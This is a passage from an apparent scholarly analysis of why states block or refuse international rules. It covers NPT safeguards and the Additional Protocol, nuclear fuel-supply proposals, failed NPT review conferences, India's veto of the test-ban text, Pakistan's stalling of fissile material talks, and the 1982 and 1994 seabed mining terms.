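Sweden made a similar argument in 1974. Its delegate, Inga Thorsson, had called the treaty "discriminatory by nature", and the Soviet delegate accused such critics of weakening it. In the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1974), she replied that the whole world should support the treaty, and that the nuclear powers were weakening it by neglecting Article VI. Sweden used the complaint about discrimination to demand more from the nuclear powers, and never treated it as a reason to leave.

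The sponsors of the 1968 resolution made some concessions on wording, adding paragraphs on peaceful use and disarmament and changing the verb so that the Assembly "commends" the treaty rather than "endorses" it. These changes did not alter the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Romania, which had demanded equal security and equal controls for all, still voted in favour.

Of the 25 states that voted against the treaty or abstained, all except India eventually joined, including France, Brazil and Argentina. Some took decades, and by then many had other reasons to join, such as the end of military rule or of the Cold War. Israel and Pakistan voted for the treaty but never joined. Each saw a nearby enemy as a threat to its survival, and that fear predicted long-term refusal better than delegates' statements about equality did.

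### What safeguards cost

Money was rarely a serious reason to stay out. According to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), safeguards would cost members about €172 million in 2026, or 39 per cent of the regular budget, at an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Dividing the 2026 safeguards budget by the number of checks in 2024 gives roughly €57,000 for each, though much of the money pays for laboratories, analysts and equipment.

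Members share the bill in roughly the same proportions as the UN budget. Twenty-one pay the UN's minimum rate, which is at most €1,724 a year each for safeguards and €4,390 for the whole agency. The United States starts from a rate of 25 per cent, or about €43 million for safeguards. The United States, a nuclear-weapon state, therefore pays the largest share of a system that mainly inspects other countries.

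The agency has also protected poorer members from increases in safeguards costs. Safeguards became its largest programme in the late 1970s, as the NPT brought in more countries to inspect, according to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from VCDNP, a Vienna research centre. Under an arrangement called "shielding", poorer members paid only part of their normal rate for safeguards, and richer ones made up the difference. Members voted in 2000 to phase this out (IAEA, 2000), but the group with the longest transition has 25 years to reach its full rate and is paying 88 per cent of it in 2026. Some shielding still applies to 122 of the 180 members, though most of the relief has gone, and 32 others cover the gap.

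Developing countries did complain about how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent its money. In 1995, according to an IAEA record, Indonesia asked members to finance technical assistance on the same footing as safeguards. The compulsory budget pays for inspections, while much of the help with medicine, farming and power depends on voluntary contributions. The amounts are small for each state, but the arrangement gives a poorer country some reason to think that its own obligations are compulsory while the help it gets in return is optional.

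A tight budget can also weaken the rule without anyone objecting to its text. The IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* kept to zero real growth, while the amount of nuclear material under inspection continued to rise. According to Carlson and Tilemann (2026), the agency has also had staff at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant since the start of the war there, and they have produced over 360 public reports.

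States with almost no nuclear material have even less work to do, because a small quantities protocol suspends most of the reporting and inspection duties in their safeguards agreements. The limits include one kilogram of plutonium or similar material and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The original version also excluded countries with nuclear material in a reactor or other facility. Dozens of states have such a protocol.

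In 2005 the IAEA's board judged that the original small quantities protocol was a weakness in the system, because a country could plan a reactor while telling the agency almost nothing. A revised text restored regular reports and required early notice of plans to build. Fifteen states were still using the old text at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about whether they comply. Most of them have probably just not got round to adopting the new text. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol in 2024 as it prepared to run its first reactor, so its duties increased as its programme grew.

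### The Additional Protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while its declared plants passed inspection. North Korea had also hidden activities. Inspectors could visit only the facilities that a state declared, and only certain parts of those (NTI, *IAEA Additional Protocol*, 2021). The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state signs in addition to its existing one.

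A state with a protocol must report much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit undeclared places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They may also take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium long after enrichment has stopped.

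An Additional Protocol is hardly a burden for a country with no nuclear industry, since it has little to declare or have inspected. A May 2024 table in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Membership, Safeguards Agreements, and Additional Protocols* (2021) lists Andorra, Angola and Antigua and Barbuda among the states with a protocol in force. At the end of 2024, 137 of 188 non-nuclear-armed states had one, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had an ordinary safeguards agreement but no protocol, and four had neither.

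Many of the 47 are small countries that have never explained why. The important refusals come from states with reactors, enrichment plants or plans for them. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not signed. Algeria signed in 2018 but had still not brought its protocol into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

Brazil officially objects to the Additional Protocol because the nuclear-weapon states have not made enough progress on disarmament. Its 2008 defence strategy said it would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until they did. Brazil does not reject inspection in principle. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that tracks nuclear policy, lists it among 22 countries that took part in an IAEA programme in 2022 and 2023 to develop and support nuclear verification. South Africa supports the protocol as long as it stays voluntary. Under draft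 text from the 2022 NPT review conference, signing an additional protocol is a "sovereign decision".

Brazil also has practical reasons to resist more intrusive inspections. It enriches uranium at Resende with centrifuges it designed itself, and in 2004 it hid them from inspectors behind panels, saying that it was protecting commercial secrets. The two sides compromised on a partial view. Brazil is developing a reactor for a submarine, which raises similar questions about access to sensitive designs. More intrusive inspections would threaten both programmes even if the five nuclear powers disarmed and Brazil considered the treaty fair.

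Argentina's position is tied to Brazil's. The two were nuclear rivals until they agreed to inspect each other, which they have done through a joint agency since 1991. Both say these inspections already provide strong assurance. Argentina has less to hide from inspectors than Brazil, but if it signed alone, it would accept obligations that Brazil had refused and might unsettle their arrangement. Its objection is therefore more about equality with Brazil than about the five nuclear powers.

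Egypt's objection is also regional. It voted for the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1981, and it says it will not take on further duties while Israel stays outside the treaty and keeps uninspected facilities. Israel's accession would probably do more to change Egypt's position than disarmament by the United States or any amount of technical aid. Nobody has been able to offer Israel's accession, so whether Egypt would then sign is untested.

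Iran's case shows that incentives can persuade a state to accept inspections for a while. Iran signed the Additional Protocol on inspections in 2003 and applied it until 2006, when the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council. It applied the protocol again from 2016, under a deal that lifted sanctions, and stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored them. Iran's use of the protocol as a bargaining chip suggests that it did not object to inspection in principle.

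### The fuel-supply proposals

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope. The centrifuges that produce this fuel can, if run for longer, enrich uranium to the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. Since Article IV protects peaceful enrichment, a country can legally build most of what it needs for a bomb and then leave the treaty.

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed allowing enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel to extract plutonium only in plants under multinational control. In February 2004 US President George W. Bush proposed a simpler and less equal plan. Supplier countries would refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Countries that gave up these activities would get a reliable supply of fuel at a reasonable price.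 Like the NPT, the plan would have turned the existing distribution of technology into a permanent rule.

In 2006 six supplier states, including the United States, Russia and France, proposed backup fuel supplies for customers that had chosen not to enrich uranium, in case a supplier cut them off for political reasons. The same year, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, pledged $50 million towards a fuel reserve owned by the IAEA if governments contributed another $100 million. The NTI's offer did not require countries to renounce enrichment.

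A country that would never enrich uranium had almost nothing to lose from these offers. It would keep buying fuel as before and would have insurance against being cut off. Many developing countries were still suspicious. South Africa warned in 2006 that the plans could create a new cartel of suppliers. Brazil and Egypt argued that the proposals threatened rights that Article IV guarantees. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, rejected the idea that some peaceful activities were too sensitive for its members. In 2009, developing states on the IAEA's board declined to approve further work on the proposals.

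Several objectors had a practical interest in enrichment as well as a concern for their rights. Brazil had just opened its enrichment plant. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would revive an old one, and South Africa, which has large uranium deposits and once enriched uranium for its own bombs, was considering enriching again. A rule that limited enrichment to the states already doing it would have left Argentina and South Africa buying from them. The proposals may even have encouraged such plans by giving governments a reason to start enriching before the rule took effect.

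Canada, a major uranium exporter, had the same commercial worry but did not frame it as discrimination. It opposed a permanent ban on sales of enrichment technology because it might want to enrich its own uranium one day. By 2008 the United States had given up on the ban and accepted conditions on sales instead.

The proposals that survived were fuel reserves that did not require any country to give up enrichment. In November 2009 the IAEA's board approved a Russian reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, by 23 votes to 8 with 3 abstentions. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa were among the eight. In December 2010 the board approved the IAEA's own fuel bank by 28 votes to none, with 6 abstentions. The 2010 decision explicitly preserves members' rights to build their own fuel plants.

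Opposition fell in the second vote partly because the board's membership had changed. Of the eight earlier opponents, three had left the board, Pakistan was absent, and Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained. Those four withheld their support even though the restriction had been dropped and the fuel would belong to an international agency rather than to Russia. Kenya, Cameroon and Peru, which had no enrichment plans to protect, voted yes.

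The agency later chose a site at the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan and signed contracts to buy fuel from a Kazakh and a French supplier, the agency's largest purchase since it was founded in 1957, according to World Nuclear News' *Amano calls for funding for IAEA safeguards activities*. The fuel arrived in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to run one large reactor for about three years, so it is a small remnant of a plan to stop new countries from enriching uranium.

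### Rights, rivals and commercial interests

The states that objected most often had different things at stake.

| State | Additional Protocol | Fuel-supply limits | Interest apart from rights and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Refused | Opposed | Enrichment plant, submarine reactor |
| Argentina | Refused | Opposed | Enrichment plans, parity with Brazil |
| Egypt | Refused | Opposed | Israel's position outside the NPT |
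| South Africa | In force since 2002 | Opposed | Possible return to enrichment |
| Canada | In force since 2000 | Opposed a ban on sales | Uranium exports |

None of these states refused because of what compliance would cost its government, which supports half of the claim under examination. The evidence for the other half, that rights and status drove the resistance, is weaker. Rights best explain the resistance where they mean a particular future option, such as enriching uranium. South Africa accepted intrusive inspection but opposed limits on fuel technology, which makes sense if it wanted to keep that option rather than avoid scrutiny. Canada, a close American ally with no grievance about its rank, took a similar view of the sales ban.

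Refusals motivated by status alone are harder to find. Every state in the table that persistently refused had a commercial project or a rival, and states with neither mostly signed the protocol and voted for the fuel bank. Complaints about discrimination did help the objectors gather allies. Most of the Non-Aligned Movement had no enrichment programme at stake, but its members backed a common position that protected Argentina's and Brazil's plans. The restriction might have had a better chance without that support.

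States can also care about their status relative to their neighbours. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in return for a side payment, nuclear cooperation with the United States. Although it accepted a lower status than the nuclear powers, it would not accept one below Saudi Arabia or Egypt, and it obtained a clause that lets it seek new terms if Washington gives another country in the region a better deal.

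States did not need a veto over most of these limits. A state could decline the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA's board could outvote opponents of the fuel reserves. The exception was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that adopts its rules by consensus and includes Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. In 2011 it agreed that buyers of enrichment technology must, among other conditions, have an Additional Protocol. Because Argentina and Brazil could have blocked this condition, the group let buyers meet it instead by belonging to a regional system of nuclear accounting and control, such as the one those two countries run together.

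## Who blocked the nuclear negotiations

Argentina and Brazil never had to use their veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but governments did block consensus in other nuclear negotiations. If resentment of unequal treatment were the main cause of vetoes, states without nuclear weapons should have done most of the blocking, since they complain the most.

### The review conferences

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet about every five years to review how it is working and agree on a final document. The rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but members have always relied on consensus. Arms Control Today's *10th NPT Review Conference* lists failures in 1980, 1990, 2005 and 2015. The 2022 and 2026 conferences also failed, so six of the eleven have failed in total.

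| Conference | Who refused | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Non-aligned and nuclear-weapon states, against each other | Pace of disarmament |
| 1990 | Mexico and others | No call for a test ban |
| 2005 | United States, Egypt, Iran | Earlier disarmament promises, Israel, criticism of Iran |
| 2015 | United States, United Kingdom, Canada | Deadline for a conference on a Middle East zone |
| 2022 | Russia | Ukraine's control of an occupied power plant |
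| 2026 | United States and Iran, against each other | A paragraph on Iran |

The treaty stays in force when a conference fails, so a state that blocks a conference loses only some goodwill and the next round of promises. This makes k small in the blocking condition. These refusals show what governments dislike, but not how much they would give up to avoid it.

The clearest block over fairness came in 1990. According to the Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000), Britain and the United States called a ban on nuclear tests a long-term objective and would not commit to negotiating one. Mexico led a group that refused any final declaration without that commitment. Mexico had no weapons programme to protect, and it had already joined a treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America. Talks on a test ban began in 1994, though probably more because the Cold War had ended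 than because of Mexico's veto.

The president of the 1985 conference, Mohamed Shaker of Egypt, had avoided a similar breakdown by giving the opposing views separate passages in the final document. *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that one scholar called this a "bogus consensus". Still, it allowed every government to accept the rest of the text.

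In 1995, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years were ending, the non-nuclear states could trade their support for extending it. A majority of members could extend the treaty, so no single state could prevent an extension, but the nuclear powers wanted broad support. UNIDIR describes how the non-aligned states used this to obtain a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Members then extended the treaty indefinitely, which left the non-aligned states with little leverage if the resolution was not carried out.

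Several states blocked progress at the 2005 conference. In 2000 all members had agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, but the Bush administration had since rejected some of them. *Politics and Protection* (Johnson 2005) describes how the United States refused to treat the 2000 outcome as a basis for the review, while Egypt refused an agenda that left it out. Members agreed on an agenda only in the second week and on a work programme at the end of the sixteenth day, which left the committees little more than five days for substantive discussion.

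The negotiations made little progress. Iran demanded that a paragraph about its nuclear programme be deleted, and Iran and Egypt blocked the report on regional issues. Egypt also refused to attach a text on withdrawal from the treaty to another committee's report, which the United States then blocked. An American official later told Congress that Egypt was "second to none in creating obstacles". Egypt's ambassador said he was defending the "balance of commitments" between the nuclear powers and other countries, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Meeting Sputters*.

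I count Egypt in 2005 as a second case of a state blocking agreement because of unequal treatment, although its rivalry with Israel was also a factor. Egypt was trying to preserve an existing promise rather than win a new right. Johnson reports that several non-aligned states preferred no document to one that weakened the commitments of 2000.

The 2015 negotiations broke down over the Middle East zone. Members had agreed in 2010 to hold a conference on the zone by 2012, but it never took place, and the new draft set a deadline of 1 March 2016. Davenport (2015), in *Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting*, reports that the United States objected to "an arbitrary deadline" but would have accepted everything else. Britain and Canada joined the United States in objecting. The zone would have included Israel, which attended only as an observer, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, thanked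 the United States afterwards.

Iran's delegate, speaking for the non-aligned states, said they would join the consensus on the same text despite many reservations, according to the United Nations' *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as Positions Harden* (2015). Cuba's delegate called the treaty discriminatory at the same meeting, but two nuclear powers and an ally prevented agreement.

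Russia alone blocked consensus at the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conference. The draft stressed the importance of Ukrainian control over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had seized that March. Russia's delegate called some paragraphs "blatantly political" (The Daily Star, *Nuclear disarmament text blocked by Russia at UN*). Many states without nuclear weapons thought the disarmament section was weak. Costa Rica's ambassador said the document was "well below our expectations" but that her country would have joined the consensus anyway (Rosa Hernández and Kimball, 2022, *Russia Blocks NPT Conference Consensus Over Ukraine*).

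The most recent conference ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026, a few months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. One paragraph of the final draft was still in brackets, which usually mark disagreement. It said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

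The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward for adoption, and he said afterwards that no single state had blocked it. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that putting it forward would have forced Iran to object in public if Viet had kept the paragraph, or the United States to do so if he had removed it. The American delegation then proposed adopting the section on improving future reviews as a separate decision. Russia and China opposed this, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also lists Iran as an opponent.

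The nuclear powers had more influence than their public refusals suggest, because they could also get text removed during drafting without vetoing the document. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five working together in 2026 to remove specific disarmament commitments, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The text shrank from thirteen pages to eight, losing criticism of expanding arsenals and a call to stop producing material for weapons.

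States that complained of discrimination did block conferences, most clearly in 1990 and 2005. In 2015 and 2022, however, they were willing to accept texts they considered inadequate. They may value the treaty more because they have no arsenal to fall back on. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of the last three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. None of those issues was the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

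### India and the test ban

Blocking a binding treaty is stronger evidence than blocking a declaration, because it stops a rule. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated it from 1994 to 1996 and needed the agreement of all 61 members.

India had long supported a test ban. Its ambassador to the UN, Prakash Shah, recalled that India had been the first country to propose one, in 1954 (United Nations (1996)). In January 1996 India put forward three papers that tied the treaty to a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. It also wanted explicit language against new and improved weapons. The five nuclear powers had carried out about 2,000 tests between them, while India had carried out one. The nuclear powers could also keep maintaining and refining their designs with computers and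 laboratory experiments. A ban on explosions alone would therefore have restricted them much less than it restricted India.

India's argument had merit, but India also wanted to keep its option to build nuclear weapons. In June 1996 its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that India could not accept limits on its capability while other countries refused to commit to giving up their weapons. The American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the treaty only to keep its nuclear option (RFE/RL 1996). India tested five devices in May 1998, which supports Ledogar's claim that it wanted to keep that option. Whether India would have signed in return for a disarmament timetable is unknown, because none of the nuclear powers would offer one.

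India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but made no serious effort to stop it. The difference in 1996 was Article XIV of the test-ban treaty, under which the treaty takes effect only after 44 listed states ratify it. These are the states that took part in the conference's 1996 work and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list includes India, Pakistan and Israel. Britain, China and Russia had pushed for such a clause because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test. Pakistan agreed, and its ambassador, Munir Akram, said that if one nuclear-capable state stayed out, "the treaty is dead" (The Independent's *India blocks treaty to ban N-tests*).

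The chairman added the list to the draft on 28 June, after India had announced that it would not sign. Ghose said that denying a sovereign state its right of voluntary consent was unprecedented, and that a few countries apparently wanted to impose obligations on India. The clause did not oblige India to do anything, but the treaty could not take effect for any country without India, so India could expect years of pressure to sign.

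On 20 August India blocked consensus on the text. It also refused to let the conference send it to the General Assembly in any form, according to the United Nations (1996). Two days later the conference gave up. Australia then submitted the text directly to the Assembly, where India had no veto. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

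### Pakistan and the fissile material talks

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A treaty banning its production for weapons would limit how many bombs a state could build. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate one, on terms that the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon had worked out with the other delegations. The mandate called for a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty". It did not settle whether the treaty would cover existing material, but Shannon's report allowed delegations to raise the matter during the talks.

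The talks hardly started. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998, after the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, and the conference did not renew it. China then wanted parallel negotiations on weapons in space, which the United States opposed. In July 2004 the United States announced that it would support only a treaty without verification. Johnson writes that this shocked many delegations but pleased India, Israel and Pakistan, which were the treaty's main targets and all had misgivings about it.

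The Obama administration restored US support for verification, and on 29 May 2009 the conference adopted a work programme that included negotiations under the 1995 terms. Pakistan joined the consensus, but over the following months it refused to agree on the practical arrangements needed to begin, such as the schedule. The conference must adopt a new programme every year, so this one lapsed at the end of 2009. From January 2010, Pakistan openly opposed a new programme that included the talks.

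Pakistan argued that a ban on future production would leave every state with the stockpile it already had, and that India's was larger. Suppose one country has enough material for 100 weapons and its rival has enough for 200. A production ban would stop the first country from catching up, while the second could still turn all its stock into weapons. Pakistan therefore wanted the treaty to cover past production as well.

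Pakistan also objected to the exemption nuclear suppliers gave India in 2008, which let India import uranium for its power reactors and save its own uranium for bombs. Pakistan called this discriminatory and wanted similar treatment. The suppliers did not offer it, so it is unknown whether equal terms would have ended Pakistan's objection.

Pakistan might well have kept blocking for some time even with a fairer mandate. It was building new plutonium reactors at Khushab, and each year of delay let it produce more plutonium. It also feared India, which had more territory and a larger army. Pakistan's f in the blocking condition was high because of a rival, as India's had been in 1968.

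Pakistan wanted the treaty to cover existing stocks of fissile material, but India and several of the nuclear powers opposed this, so one of them would probably have vetoed a mandate that satisfied Pakistan. China has also been reluctant to accept a halt in production. Britain, France, Russia and the United States had stopped producing fissile material for weapons by 2005, but in 2022 China opposed a line in the review conference's draft calling for a voluntary halt.

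While Pakistan was openly blocking the talks, China, India and Israel did not have to say how much verification they would accept or what they would do about their own stocks, so any objections they had could stay hidden. Even without Pakistan's objection, the talks might not have produced a treaty.

### Whose options were at stake

India and Pakistan each blocked a rule that would have limited their own weapons. Each called the rule discriminatory, with some justification. But many countries without a weapons option had the same complaint and did not block either treaty, and most of the non-aligned states voted for the test ban in 1996. The complaint seems to have led to a veto only where a state also had a capability to protect.

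The review conferences fit this pattern less well. In 2015 the United States was protecting an ally's arsenal rather than its own, and Canada had no nuclear weapons. Russia in 2022 was defending its position in a war. Iran, which has enriched uranium far beyond what power reactors need, counts as a near-capable state. Mexico in 1990 is the clearest exception, and Egypt in 2005 is a partial one. Both blocked non-binding documents and lost little by doing so.

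In the nuclear negotiations, the states that vetoed binding rules were the ones with the most to lose from them. This is evidence against the idea that states with nothing to regulate are the most likely to block a rule. Status served as a justification and may have made the vetoes easier to defend at home, but concerns about status alone blocked only declarations.

### What a majority vote could change

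India would have stopped the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva if the UN General Assembly had not voted to adopt it in 1996. The treaty opened for signature that September, and most states had signed by the end of the year, according to Arnett, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*. Signatories then built a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions, which works even though the treaty is not in force. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, although the United States has accused China and Russia of secret tests.

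It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the treaty. All five nuclear powers had stopped testing by the end of July 1996, before the Assembly voted on it. The treaty probably made resuming tests more embarrassing. At the 2026 review conference, most members defended the treaty, and the United States failed to remove language supporting it from the draft.

The vote could not bind India to the treaty or bring the treaty into force. Australia had submitted the text unchanged, including the list of 44 states that all had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. A majority could in principle have dropped the list, but Britain, China and Russia might then have refused to sign. The vote therefore got around India's veto in Geneva but left India and the other 43 states each able to block entry into force.

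Several supporters of the treaty have used that second veto. The United States signed first, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China has signed but not ratified, and told the review conferences of 2000 and 2005 that its legislature was still working on the matter. Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States. The treaty therefore lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, and lacking even one would keep it out of force. A state can veto this way by doing nothing, which is easier than refusing consensus in front of other diplomats.

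Majorities could do even less about fissile material. In 2012 the General Assembly set up a group of experts to study a treaty, and only Pakistan voted against it. The group met in 2014 and 2015 and described the options in detail, but it had no power to negotiate. Countries that wanted a ban could have written one in another forum without Pakistan. But India would then have had a reason to stay out too, and a treaty without either of them would have missed two of the states still producing material for weapons.

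In 2017, supporters of disarmament used their majority at a UN conference to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, by 122 votes to 1 with one abstention. The treaty bans nuclear weapons for all parties on equal terms, so it avoids the inequality that India objected to in 1968. It entered into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India, took part in the negotiations or has joined.

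## Deep seabed mining and the ozone layer

Developing countries had also relied on a majority in 1982, when they outvoted the United States on rules for mining the deep seabed. Most countries with mining companies stayed out until the others gave up most of what they had won. In the ozone talks a few years later, India and China stayed out until richer countries agreed to pay. In both cases, poorer states wanted a share of the benefits in return for a rule that covered everyone.

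### The seabed terms of 1982

Potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on parts of the deep ocean floor. In *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, Treves traces the idea of sharing them to a 1967 speech by Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national limits and its minerals were "the common heritage of mankind". The number of independent states had doubled in the decade before Pardo spoke, and many of the new ones distrusted the existing law of the sea.

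Only a few Western and Japanese consortia and some state programmes had the technology to attempt mining. Part XI of the 1982 Convention placed them under an International Seabed Authority, to which every party would belong. The Authority would license miners and run its own mining company, the Enterprise. The text published by the United Nations required each applicant to survey an area large enough for two mines, divide it into halves of equal estimated value, and hand over its data on both. The Authority chose which half to keep for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The applicant could not know which half it would lose, so it had a reason to divide the area fairly.

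Every contractor also had to promise to supply its mining technology to the Enterprise whenever the Authority asked, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", if the Enterprise could not buy something equally good on the open market. A contractor could use somebody else's technology only if the owner promised in writing to do the same. Developing countries working a reserved half could claim the same right. Companies would be paid for these compulsory sales, but they could not refuse the customer, which would be a competitor.

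Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. For up to 25 years, the Authority would cap total nickel production from the seabed. The cap equalled the growth in world nickel consumption over the five years before seabed production began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. If consumption rose from 600,000 to 700,000 tonnes in those five years and later to 800,000, the cap would be 100,000 tonnes plus 60,000, or 160,000. The Enterprise had a reserved share of 38,000 tonnes, and no other operation could produce more than 46,500 a year, so there would be room for two full-size private mines and part of a third, and later companies would have to wait.

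The parties would also finance the first mine of the Enterprise, which would compete with American companies. They would provide half the money as interest-free loans, divided according to the UN budget scale, and guarantee the Enterprise's borrowing for the other half. The United States paid 25 per cent of the UN budget, so if the mine and its processing plant had cost $1 billion, it would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million.

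### The vote and the American objections

The conference had worked by consensus for years, with each state expected to accept some articles it disliked as part of a package. In early 1981 the new Reagan administration paused the talks for a year to review the American position, according to the Multinational Monitor (1982). When the Americans came back, the conference offered concessions, including a guaranteed seat on the Authority's 36-member Council for the largest consumer of the minerals. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, would accept the changes only if the conference adopted them by consensus, according to the United Nations' *181st Plenary meeting* (1982). The United States asked for a roll-call vote instead, and on 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.

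In his statement of 9 July (Reagan Library, 1982), Ronald Reagan said the Convention's mining rules would deter development, give the United States too little influence over decisions, and allow amendments to bind it without its approval. He also objected to the compulsory transfer of private technology, the possibility of national liberation movements sharing in the benefits, and the lack of assured access for future miners. He found most of the rest of the Convention acceptable.

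Reagan also conceded that world markets did not yet justify mining the seabed, so the present cost to American companies was close to zero. He was defending the right to develop a future industry, as India and Brazil did in the cases discussed earlier, but on behalf of the world's richest state. The other three states that voted no had different reasons. Israel's delegate said the Convention gave standing to the Palestine Liberation Organization, according to JTA's *Israel and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*, while Turkey and Venezuela had disputes over sea boundaries.

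The abstainers included Britain, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and most of the Soviet bloc. Reagan noted that the states voting no or abstaining provided more than 60 per cent of UN contributions. The Convention used the UN scale to divide the cost of the Enterprise, so governments that had not voted for the Convention would have had to provide more than 60 per cent of the money.

Some developing countries thought the conference had already conceded too much. A resolution adopted with the Convention protected companies that had invested early. In the United Nations' *177a. sesión* (1982), Sierra Leone's delegate called the draft resolution unbalanced and inequitable because it would restore legitimacy to the mining laws that France, Britain, the United States and West Germany had each passed on their own.

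Britain declined to sign and said it would seek a revision, which took nearly twelve years to agree. In the House of Lords in December 1982, one peer asked whether a government that had failed to get agreement in eight years could expect it in two more (Hansard (1982)).

### What the 1994 agreement removed

By November 1993 the Convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, almost all from developing countries. Those countries faced opening the Authority a year later without the governments that were supposed to finance it. Metal prices were low, nobody was mining the seabed, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had weakened the case for a state-owned mining company. Developing countries therefore gave up little at the time by making the concessions that industrial countries wanted. The General Assembly adopted the revision on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

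The United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) left the old text unchanged and listed the clauses that "shall not apply".

| Rule in 1982 | What the 1994 Agreement did |
|---|---|
| Parties finance the Enterprise's first mine | Ended the duty; the Enterprise must begin through joint ventures (section 2) |
| Council decides most matters by two-thirds or three-quarters | Gave groups of states a block on decisions (section 3) |
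| A review conference can change the mining system for all parties by a three-quarters majority | Dropped the conference (section 4) |
| Contractors must supply technology on request | Dropped the duty; buyers go to the open market, and governments promise to cooperate (section 5) |
| Cap on nickel production | Dropped the cap and applied ordinary trade rules (section 6) |
| Compensation for developing countries that mine on land | Limited aid to money from contractors and voluntary gifts (section 7) |
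| Annual fee of $1 million and fixed production charges | Dropped both; the Authority sets rates in line with mining on land (section 8) |

The voting changes matter most here because they replaced the majority's power with vetoes for particular groups. The Council has 36 members, and the Agreement treats four groups of them as chambers. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers or importers of the minerals, the biggest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters. The fourth consists of the developing countries elected to the other seats. A decision with two-thirds support still fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three investor states can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

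The Agreement made it even harder to reject a mining application. When the Authority's expert commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investor states can therefore block a rejection. If the Council does nothing, the application is normally approved after 60 days.

The Agreement also offers a permanent Council seat to the state that had the largest economy on 16 November 1994, the day the Convention entered into force. That state is the United States, and the seat would remain its own even if China's economy became larger. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 date, the clause grants a lasting privilege based on a state's position on one date, but here the developing countries agreed to it to bring in a rich state.

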